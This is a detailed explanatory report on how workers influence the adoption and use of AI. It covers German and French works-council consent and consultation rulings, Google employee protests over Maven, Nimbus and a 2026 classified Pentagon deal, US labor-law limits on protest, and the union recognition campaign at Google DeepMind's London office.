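Employees may elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent employees, though many small firms have none. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent before it introduces technology "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court applies this to any technology capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

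Most AI systems at work meet that test because they record what their users do. Even Südwesttextil, a textile employers' association, accepts in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that introducing AI regularly requires the council's consent. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. If Copilot writes the minutes of a meeting, readers can see who said what.

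The council can also get an outside expert to help it understand the technology, at the employer's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

If the council and the employer cannot agree on a monitoring question, either can take it to a conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*). Each side names the same number of members, and the two sides agree on a neutral chair or ask the labor court to appoint one. The board first votes without the chair. If there is no majority, it votes again with the chair, who therefore often has the deciding vote. The board's ruling takes the place of an agreement, and a court will overturn it only on limited grounds, such as a legal error or an unreasonable balance between the two sides'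 interests.

A council can block a tool until the board rules, but the board can approve the tool over its objections. The board is more likely to set conditions, such as who may see the records and whether managers may use them in discipline, than to ban the tool. Employees still have more say than under US law, which lets an employer that reaches an impasse with a union impose its last offer.

The resulting agreement, called a works agreement, binds the employer toward nearly everyone at the workplace (senior executives are the main exception). Either side can usually end it with three months' notice, but terms on matters that need the works council's consent stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

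The consent right is much weaker over job cuts. If a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change that will eliminate jobs, it must negotiate with the council, but it can go ahead without agreement. The council can usually force the company to accept a plan for severance and other compensation, through the conciliation board if necessary. This is close to the American distinction between bargaining over a decision and bargaining over its effects.

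Some uses of AI in personnel decisions also need the works council's consent. The law firm Covington (2026) gives the example of a tool that filters employees to decide whom to lay off. It thinks a general assistant such as Copilot would not usually fall under this rule, although the monitoring rule may still apply. The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform the council before using a high-risk system, but it does not give the council a right to refuse one.

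### Why the Hamburg council lost

The works council lost the best-known German case on generative AI. A global maker of medical technology let its employees use ChatGPT and similar tools for work through private accounts that they paid for themselves, and it published guidelines on its intranet. The council asked for a temporary injunction to stop employees from using the tools and to make the company take down the guidelines (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

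The Hamburg Labor Court ruled against the works council on January 16, 2024. The council had relied on its consent rights over workplace conduct rules, monitoring technology and health protection, but the court found that none applied, Employment Law Worldview reports. The court rejected the monitoring argument because it saw no risk of surveillance when employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser, according to Bird & Bird. The employer did not run the accounts and could not look up what employees had typed.

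The ruling gives employers less freedom than it seems to. A company that buys ChatGPT licenses for its staff can usually see some record of how they use it, so the monitoring rule very likely applies. Most companies have good reason to buy licenses, since employees who paste confidential documents into private accounts put company data at risk. The Hamburg employer avoided the consent rule by having staff use private accounts, which many companies would consider unsafe. The ruling also came from a lower court, on an urgent application.

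In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the German union federation DGB calls for stronger rights through new, clear rules on co-determination, the German term for these consent rights.

### The French duty to consult

A French company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council before it introduces "new technologies" or makes a major change to working conditions. The council has a right to precise written information, enough time to study it, and a reasoned reply to its comments. The process takes one month, or two if the council appoints an expert, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The employer may then introduce the technology even if the council's opinion is negative, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains in *Nanterre Court Of Justice Issues First Decision About Introduction Of AI* (2025).

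If an employer skips the consultation, the committee can ask a judge who hears urgent cases to order it, suspend the tool in the meantime, and set a daily penalty for disobedience. France's highest court for such cases, the Cour de cassation (2024), confirmed that judges have these powers shortly before the first ruling below.

| Court and date | Tools | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 14, 2025 | Several applications, including Finovox, which detects forged documents, and Synthesia, which generates videos | Suspended them until the consultation ended |
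| Créteil, July 15, 2025 | Generative AI at two magazine publishers owned by Infopro Digital | Suspended it until the consultation ended |
| Paris, September 2, 2025 | MedIAGen, a generative AI platform, and Raiponse, a human resources chatbot, at the public broadcaster France Télévisions | Suspended MedIAGen's rollout but not Raiponse |
| Nanterre, January 29, 2026 | Napta and Cornerstone Skills, which record employees' skills, at the software company CS Group | Suspended the rollout of both |
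| Paris, February 10, 2026 | A trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 | Ruled that the employer did not have to consult |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 21, 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editing assistant at a specialist media company | Suspended them until the consultation ended |

Employers have made two main arguments in these cases: that they were only testing the tool, and that it was not really new.

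A company may try out a tool without consulting its works council while it decides whether to adopt it, but not once it has decided to adopt it. In the first Nanterre case, the company said its tools were still in a pilot phase, but it had made Finovox available to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer and had trained the whole communications department on Synthesia. The judge considered this a first rollout. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a Paris judge had made a similar distinction in January 2024, in a case about a platform on which employees logged the time they spent on each task.

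The employer in the Copilot case stayed within this limit by running a four-month trial for volunteers. The committee had argued that Copilot was a major change to working conditions, but the judge also thought its effect on them was very limited and observed that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*. The committee might have had a stronger case if it had called Copilot a new technology, because judges have set a lower threshold for that category.

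**New technology.** The France Télévisions judge explained that, before 2018, the law required consultation only on important technology projects likely to affect jobs, pay or working conditions. The current text simply refers to "the introduction of new technologies", so the judge held that it was enough for the technology to be capable of affecting employees (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025*, 2025). It did not matter that using MedIAGen was optional or that about 800 people had been using it since 2024.

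The committee lost on Raiponse because the company had consulted it on the first version in 2022. The new version ran on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, but the judge considered the update mostly an addition of topics and documents. That is hard to reconcile with the judge's view that AI is obviously a new technology. Still, the ruling suggests that employers need not consult over every upgrade.

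An upgrade that adds few new functions can still require consultation if the company uses it differently. At CS Group, the judge accepted that the old software already used AI and that the new tools did little more. But only two business units had used the old software, whereas the new tools would cover everyone and feed into annual reviews, assignments and training, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026).

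The Paris Court of Appeal's decision carries the most weight of the six because the others are first-instance emergency orders. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere, and that it was irrelevant that some employees had already been using AI on their own. Part of the case concerned general tools such as ChatGPT, which the company had regulated through an IT policy, much as the Hamburg employer had done with its guidelines. The results differed because the French test is whether the technology is new and could affect work, while the main German test is whether the employer could use it to monitor people.

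Compliance is still uneven. On September 30, 2026, the union CFE-CGC filed an *alarme sociale*, a formal alert, alleging that the Paris transport operator RATP had not consulted employee representatives about AI (ActuIA, *IA à la RATP*, 2026). Three weeks later, the union's Fabien Renaud said in an interview that there was still no official dialogue on the subject (Redon, *IA à la RATP*, 2026).

### Penalties and damages

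The sums in these cases are small. The Nanterre court awarded the committee €5,000 in damages in 2025, and the Créteil court awarded €5,000 to each of two committees. The Paris judge refused the France Télévisions committee's request for €10,000 because the company had at least told the committee about MedIAGen and could reasonably dispute that it had a duty to consult.

The penalties apply only if the employer disobeys the court's order. They were €1,000 a day in the first Nanterre case and in Créteil, €1,500 at France Télévisions and €500 at CS Group. CS Group, which has 2,241 employees, faced two penalties for at most 90 days each, or up to €90,000 in total. It had already paused the rollout before the judge ruled. A company that badly wanted a tool could afford €90,000, but obstructing the committee's work is also a criminal offense.

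### What happened after consultation

The Infopro Digital case shows most clearly what a suspension achieves, though most of the detail comes from the staff representatives, who are not neutral. The company argued that generative AI was not a new technology, and lost in July 2025. At the end of August it switched off only ChatGPT and an internal tool called Digi, although the order covered every generative AI tool it had given staff, according to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025).

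The consultation began in late September. The committees' expert firm spent two months on it and found that the company had informed staff poorly and had not trained them. Both committees gave negative opinions. Management rejected their requests for an AI charter and for regular consultation as the project developed, and promised only a training plan. By December 9 it had switched both tools back on, a little over three months after turning them off.

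On May 4, 2026, the company announced that it would cut all 19 permanent copy editors at the two publishers and create five posts for editors who would have to work with AI, across 26 titles. It now cited a "technological shift" as a reason, according to SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026). The two publishers had a 27 percent operating margin in 2024.

The job cuts required another consultation, which also brought a delay. In July the regional labor authority told Infopro to hand over documents that the committee's experts had been requesting for nine weeks, and strongly urged it to extend the process by at least a month, not counting August. SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026) reports that the company postponed the meeting at which one committee was due to give its opinion. Neither consultation gave the staff a way to block the company's plans.

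### Does consultation slow adoption?

French managers often object that consultation would delay them. *Webinaire IA* (2025), by Syndex, a consultancy that advises committees, lists the replies Syndex's clients hear, including that the tool is "just Copilot or ChatGPT" and that nobody could cope with consulting at every update. A delay of one or two months is a real problem when a tool may change several times a year.

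The court cases suggest that refusing to consult delays a company more than consulting does. In the first Nanterre case, the company told its committee about the tools in January 2024, and an ordinary consultation with an expert could have ended by spring. Instead, the committee sued in June, the company opened a consultation in September, and the committee returned to court in November, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*. The suspension came 13 months after the company first mentioned the tools.

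At CS Group, the committee asked for a consultation on September 17, 2025. Even with an expert involved, the consultation could have finished by mid-November, around the time the license for the old software ran out. The company had still not begun the consultation at the end of January, when a judge ordered it to do so.

These are only the disputes that reached a judge, so they are weak evidence about companies that consulted without a dispute or dropped a tool to avoid the trouble. The German system could cause longer delays, because the law sets no general deadline for the conciliation board's ruling. Companies and works councils can limit these delays by agreeing on general rules for AI in advance, so that they do not have to start again with each tool. The digital industry association Bitkom has published a guide to writing such an agreement, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*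 (2026), as has HUMAINE, a research center in Bochum, in *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026).

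## Protest and resignation at Google

Works councils have a say over the tools employees use, but not over their employer's choice of customers. Google's staff have no legal right to be consulted on that choice either, so those who objected to military work have relied on petitions, sit-ins and resignations. In 2018 they got Google to give up a Pentagon contract. In April 2026 Google signed a much broader one on the same day that more than 600 employees asked it to refuse.

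### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The first task was to build software that picked out objects in the footage, and Google supplied AI technology. Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports Google's reply that the contract was only a test on unclassified images, that the software flagged images for a person to review, and that its uses were "non-offensive". The claim about non-offensive uses was hard to rely on, since an analyst who reviews a flagged image may be looking for something to attack.

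Google employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". More than 3,000 had signed by April, and The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts the number of signatures at roughly 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran out in March 2019.

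Google published its AI principles the same month, promising not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This pledge was much narrower than the ban on "warfare technology" that the petition sought. Software that sorts drone footage doesn't obviously have injury as its main purpose, so Google could have argued that the principles allowed Maven. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

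The protest kept Google out of Maven but did not stop the program. Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the military, took over Google's part, and the Pentagon has since made Palantir's version a core military system with funding for several years.

### The 2024 sit-ins

The next large protest concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021 to build data centers there and provide cloud services to public bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. But *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars either company from shutting down its services or denying them to particular government entities. Google had been able to leave Maven by waiting for the contract to end, but leaving Nimbus would have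 required it to break its agreement with a government.

On April 16, 2024, employees held sit-ins at several Google offices. In Sunnyvale, California, more than a dozen went to the floor where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had an office. Kurian was out, and some taped up a banner in his office that read "Thomas Kurian, Drop Project Nimbus", according to a judge's account in Legal Newsline. In New York, protesters handed out leaflets and gave speeches on the tenth floor. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired at least 28, citing its code of conduct and other policies.

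The fired workers filed a charge with the NLRB on April 29, asking for reinstatement and back pay. According to Claims Journal, they said the protest was "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". In mid-May 2026 the case was still open, and the only document on the docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), was the charge. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

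Google also took more than two years to settle with four earlier activists, engineers it had fired. The settlement came in March 2022, and neither side disclosed the terms. One of the engineers, Kathryn Spiers, concluded that Google could fire anyone if it was prepared to go to court, and that workers had "no real recourse", according to Masmoudi (2022), in *Today’s News & Commentary, March 22, 2022*.

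The 2024 protesters have got further with discrimination law. Federal law forbids employers to punish workers for opposing discrimination, and the protesters had also complained about the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let a group of them sue Google for retaliation, HR Dive reported. In July 2026 a judge in New York let part of a similar suit by another fired employee go forward, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026). Both rulings only allow the cases to continue. The cases concern how Google treated its staff, so a victory would bring the workers compensation or their jobs back but would not affect Nimbus.

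### The classified agreement of 2026

In February 2025 Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. A company blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, but nobody had standing to challenge it. The principles were a page on Google's website, so Google could edit them, just as the insurer Larkfield could edit its own in the example at the start.

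Google's military business was growing at the same time. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched a chatbot service for all its personnel, built on Google's main AI model, Gemini. Early in 2026, Google and the Pentagon began discussing classified work.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent a deal without limits. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner describes gathering about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to check compliance. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner.

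On April 27, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking Google to refuse all classified work. A classified network has no connection to the outside, so Google cannot see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. The signatories concluded that no one could check a promise about use. They also wanted Google to disclose its defense contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

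Google signed its Pentagon deal that same Monday, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The Pentagon may use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful governmental purpose". Under the agreement, the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

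Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable duty, whereas "shall not" would. He also reads the agreement as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful use. The word "lawful" rules out less than it seems to, because government agencies can legally buy commercial data about Americans and analyze it with AI, according to legal experts interviewed by Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

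According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), the letter's organizers said that Google had proposed terms to prevent these uses, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not dictate how the military fights, and that the law already sets the limits. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a few hundred engineers. It is weaker where the law does not yet cover what the technology can do, which was the signatories' main worry about surveillance.

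Google did not announce the agreement to its staff, who learned of it from the news. The closest it came was a note in an internal newsletter from Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, supporting a "consensus" on lawful use of AI. A later memo told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military. By May 4 the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune, and DeepMind's London staff had begun a union drive.

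Turner then resigned, and a Google director followed in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left in October. Later that month the research engineer Sofia Liguori quit over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. There is no public sign that Google has changed the agreement.

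### Why the protests ended differently

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon wanted | Software to pick out objects in drone video | Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose |
| When staff protested | During a contract with an end date | During negotiations |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600 at signing, 1,000 a week later |
| Share of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent | About 5 percent | About 0.5 percent |
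| Value to Google | A few million dollars | Up to $200 million, if the ceiling on its 2025 agreement still applies |
| Known penalty for refusing | None | The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused similar terms |

Too much changed between 2018 and 2026 to measure the effect of each change, but some of the usual explanations fit the facts better than others.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that companies now hope AI may replace some engineers. Her account fits most of Google's workforce and may help explain why far fewer people signed. It applies much less to the researchers who build Gemini, because rival developers compete hard to hire them.

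In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield attributed the early successes of AI staff to a coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power that came from high demand for scarce talent. By that reasoning, the scientists who protested in 2026 should still have had some leverage. Turner agreed, but thought that Google might change course if ten stars quit and would not if a hundred ordinary engineers did. Dean seemed the star most likely to quit, having signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean left in August 2026 but has not publicly indicated that the Pentagon deal was the reason. Google had signed the deal more than three months earlier, so the departure is weak evidence of what a threat to leave would have achieved in April.

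**Curbs on internal communication.** After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan. Moderators later restricted particular subjects. In October 2023, for example, they advised staff to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine, according to the complaint in the New York lawsuit. Turner, believing that Google disapproved of organizing through large channels, posted an opinion in one, noted who reacted with a heart, and approached those people privately about the petition.

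The curbs made it harder to collect signatures, and some employees had not heard of the April letter. Fear probably also deterred some from signing, since a third of the signatories asked to stay anonymous. But Pichai had information about what staff thought, including a letter that senior people had signed by name, and Google still signed the agreement.

Google's classified Pentagon deal and Maven differed less in money than the headline figures imply. Maven was worth a few million dollars when Google gave it up. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI developers, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* (2026), and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Google describes the classified deal as an amendment to an existing contract. Even $200 million is about 0.05 percent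 of Google's annual revenue, which is more than $400 billion. The classified deal also opens the way to much larger contracts, but so did Maven. Emails that The Intercept published in 2018 showed that Google's sales staff expected the Maven business to grow to $250 million a year.

In 2026 Google could point out that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms. On May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). But Google had rivals willing to do military work in 2018 too. Microsoft and Amazon already had similar military contracts, according to an open letter from researchers at the time, and Palantir was ready to take over. Competition therefore does more to explain why a successful protest has little effect on the military than why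 the 2018 protest succeeded and the 2026 one failed.

Government pressure is the clearest difference between 2018 and 2026. A company that refused in 2018 lost a contract. In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and received a designation meant to keep military contractors from using its products. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court. Google could argue that refusing posed a legal and commercial risk to the whole company.

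Even this cannot be the whole explanation, because Google had deleted its pledge a year before the Pentagon moved against Anthropic. By then its managers wanted defense work, which they had been unsure about in 2018. The pressure probably affected how weak the terms were more than whether Google would sign. The staff's task was also harder from the start, because in 2018 they had asked Google to let a small contract lapse, and in 2026 they were asking it to turn down one its managers were actively seeking.

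Classified work also weakens employees' case for a say over AI. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan identify three grounds on which workers claim that say: they are subject to AI, they make it, or they know at first hand how it works. Employees relied on the third ground in the April letter, writing that "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses. But once Gemini runs on a classified network, Google's engineers know no more than anyone else about what it does there. In 2018 an employee could find out about Maven and object to something specific, whereas anyone protesting a particular classified use after 2026 would first need a leak.

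Tan has since argued, with Clarissa Redwine, that tech workers should not put off conflict until they have a recognized union. In *The Perils of Delayed Conflict*, an excerpt from a book based on their own organizing and on interviews, Redwine and Tan (2026) call the usual drive for recognition "particularly ill-suited" to many tech workplaces. The Maven protest supports their argument, since employees won within months without a union. But the 2024 sit-ins show how risky open conflict can be for workers who have no contract and, as it turned out, little protection from labor law.

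### What US labor law protects

Some political protest counts as "mutual aid or protection" under the National Labor Relations Act. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court extended the phrase to leaflets about political questions that affected workers, such as the minimum wage. But the Court added that the Act does not protect activity whose link to employees' interests is too "attenuated."

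The NLRB's lawyers considered where that point lies in a case about two Microsoft employees. In May 2024, a group called No Azure for Apartheid started a petition calling on Microsoft to end its Azure cloud contracts with the Israeli government and protect pro-Palestinian speech at work. Months later, the two employees organized a walkout, vigil and fundraiser at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Security told them to move to public land nearby, and Microsoft fired them when they went ahead on its property.

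The firings were lawful, according to the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (July 10, 2026). The NLRB's lawyers found that the event aimed to cut Microsoft's ties with Israel, draw attention to Gaza and raise money, none of which concerned working conditions. The employees had argued that the Israeli business could damage Microsoft's reputation and profits, and so their pay, but the lawyers considered that link to working conditions too indirect. They also cited older decisions holding that the National Labor Relations Act does not protect attempts to influence a company's product or overall direction, even if those attempts might affect its finances.

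The line is therefore close to the one for bargaining in *First National Maintenance*, and employees can lose their jobs for protesting what their employer sells or who it sells to.

A protest with mixed aims is harder to classify. In a 2024 decision about a Home Depot worker who wrote "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) on a work apron, the board held that improving working conditions need only be "an objective", even if other aims are more important. The Microsoft event failed this test because its invitation only linked to a toolkit, which in turn linked to the months-old petition containing the workplace demand. *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), on the law firm blog Labor Relations Update, notes that the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the board to overturn the Home Depot decision.

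Under the same test, the Google sit-ins have a better claim. Besides the cancellation of Nimbus, their organizers demanded an end to harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff and action on what they called a mental health crisis. But the workers would have to defend their methods. In 1939 the Supreme Court held in *Fansteel* that an employer could dismiss strikers who had seized its buildings. Sitting in an unlocked office for a few hours is much milder than seizing a building, but Google would surely cite the case.

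The April 2026 letter was a far more orderly protest but probably had less legal protection. All three reported demands concerned Google's contracts and how the company chooses them. Many of the directors and vice presidents who signed are presumably supervisors, whom the Act excludes regardless of what they protest. A demand about working conditions, such as a bar on punishing anyone who declines military work, would have given the other signatories a stronger claim to protection.

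Decker (2026) notes in *September 4, 2026* that the memo does not bind the board, and a lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* says a board under another president could take a different view. The memo can still decide a case in practice, because the general counsel chooses which charges to prosecute and courts do not review a refusal to prosecute. If the agency drops an employee's charge, the employee cannot take it to the board alone.

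### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On September 25, 2025, a year after the Redmond protest, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. This was part of what the protesters had wanted. The order of events suggests that the press had more to do with the decision than the protesters did, despite its resemblance to Maven.

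Staff campaigned for almost 15 months, from the petition in May 2024 to early August 2025, and Microsoft did not announce any cut to its services for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. On August 6 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that the military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a new review nine days later and cut off the services 50 days after the report. Smith publicly credited the Guardian's reporting and said the review had found evidence to support parts of it.

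The protests may still have contributed. They had made the contracts a public issue, and in late August protesters occupied Smith's office while the review was under way, though Microsoft fired several of those involved. Employees seem to have mattered more as sources. The Guardian relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on interviews, some with people at the company, and its reporting gave Microsoft a specific allegation to check against its business records.

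Microsoft was also in a better position to act than Google. Its terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could present the decision as enforcing a rule the customer had accepted. Google's Nimbus contract reportedly bars it from cutting off a government body, and its Pentagon agreement allows any lawful use.

Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article and planned to store them with Amazon.

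## Unions inside AI developers

Google deleted its pledge on weapons in 2025 and signed the Pentagon agreement in 2026 without needing its employees' consent. Google does much of its AI research at Google DeepMind's London offices, where some staff now want a union contract, which Google could not change on its own. They have not yet won the right to negotiate one. Even if they do, UK law probably wouldn't require Google to discuss its military customers with them.

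### The DeepMind campaign

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped the pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. The organizers' broadest demand is for Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries. They also want an independent body to oversee ethics and a right of "moral refusal", which would let employees turn down particular projects, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

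The right to refuse work would restrict Google the least, since it could keep its contracts and assign the work to someone else. Steinhorn reports that the organizers are thinking of work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

In early May 2026, DeepMind employees in the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, meaning Google's agreement to bargain with the CWU and a second union, Unite. Recognition would have given about 1,000 people union representation. The vote is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff wanted, because only existing union members took part and the CWU's announcement did not give the number of voters. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was accurate for the office as a whole.

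On May 19, DeepMind rejected the request but offered talks through Acas, the UK's state-backed conciliation service. A spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The campaign was about military work, but UK employers can be forced to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

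The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, accused management of treating them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. On November 12, the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that can order an employer to recognize a union.

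### How statutory recognition works

The CAC's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the procedure for applications received from October 30, 2026, which include DeepMind's.

1. The union writes to the employer, which has ten working days to respond. If the employer refuses but is willing to negotiate, the two sides get another 20 working days, which they can extend.
2. If that fails, the union applies to the CAC, which appoints a panel of three. At least 10 percent of the workers the union wants to represent must already be members, or about 100 people in a group of 1,000. Once the panel accepts an application, the union cannot apply again for substantially the same group for three years.
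3. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the panel decides, and its first consideration is whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
4. If more than half of the unit belongs to the union, the panel normally declares the union recognized without a vote. It must still hold a ballot in some cases, for example if it has credible evidence that many members do not want the union to bargain for them.
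5. Otherwise an independent body runs a secret ballot, and the union wins if most of those who vote say yes. The employer and the union split the cost.
6. The two sides then have 30 working days to agree on how they will bargain. If they fail, and the CAC cannot help them agree, it imposes a method.

Most applications for union recognition do not reach a ballot. In the year to March 2026, the Central Arbitration Committee received 76 applications and held 11 ballots, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). It recognized the union without a vote in 16 cases, and the two sides reached a voluntary agreement in 19.

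The Employment Rights Act 2025 made several of these steps easier for unions, in two stages during 2026.

| | Before the changes | For the DeepMind application |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed to apply | 10 percent membership, plus evidence that a majority would probably favor recognition | 10 percent membership |
| Votes needed to win | A majority of votes, equal to at least 40 percent of the whole unit | A majority of votes |
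| People hired after the application | Counted, so an employer could dilute support by recruiting | Not counted |
| Union access to the workplace | From the ballot stage | From acceptance of the application |
| Complaints about threats, bribes or undue influence | Union had to show a likely effect on votes | No need to show an effect |

If 600 people in a unit of 1,200 voted, the union would now need 301 votes, down from 480 under the old rule. The organizers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the office will vote, which would give the result more authority than the law requires.

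The first two changes in the table took effect in April and the other three in October. Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) that Google's offer of talks in May delayed an application to the CAC. The delay helped the unions, because an application in the summer would have missed the October changes. The limit on new hires could matter a lot at AI developers, which recruit heavily.

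### Access to Google's offices

Unions can now also seek access to a workplace without applying for recognition. In early November, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change*). The deal lets Prospect talk to staff about joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*), but it does not give Prospect a right to bargain.

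The CAC must reject an application if an independent union already has a bargaining agreement covering even one worker in the proposed unit. If Google had recognized Prospect for some DeepMind staff before the CAC accepted the application, it could have blocked the CWU and Unite. There is no public sign that Google or Prospect plans this.

### Is a ballot set?

Press reports give different impressions of how close a vote is. Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that staff would vote "soon", while Bot Mutiny reported in mid-November that the organizers expected a ballot in the coming months. As of early December, the CAC did not appear to have published a decision to accept the application, and there was no public ballot date.

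The CAC's normal ten-working-day period for deciding whether to accept the application ended around November 26, but the panel can extend it. If the panel had accepted the application that day and every later step had taken its standard time, the ballot would have been due by about late February 2027. Recognition cases have taken about 22 weeks on average, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. At that pace, this one would end in mid-April.

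The size of the unit could cause a further delay. Bot Mutiny describes it as about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn as 1,200 employees in London. The CWU's technology branch is already in a similar dispute over who belongs in a unit at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The CAC scheduled a hearing on that dispute for October 29, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

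The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC)'s *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier joint application by the CWU and Unite concerning Google UK. The three-year bar would be a problem only if the CAC accepted that application and considered the two groups of workers substantially the same.

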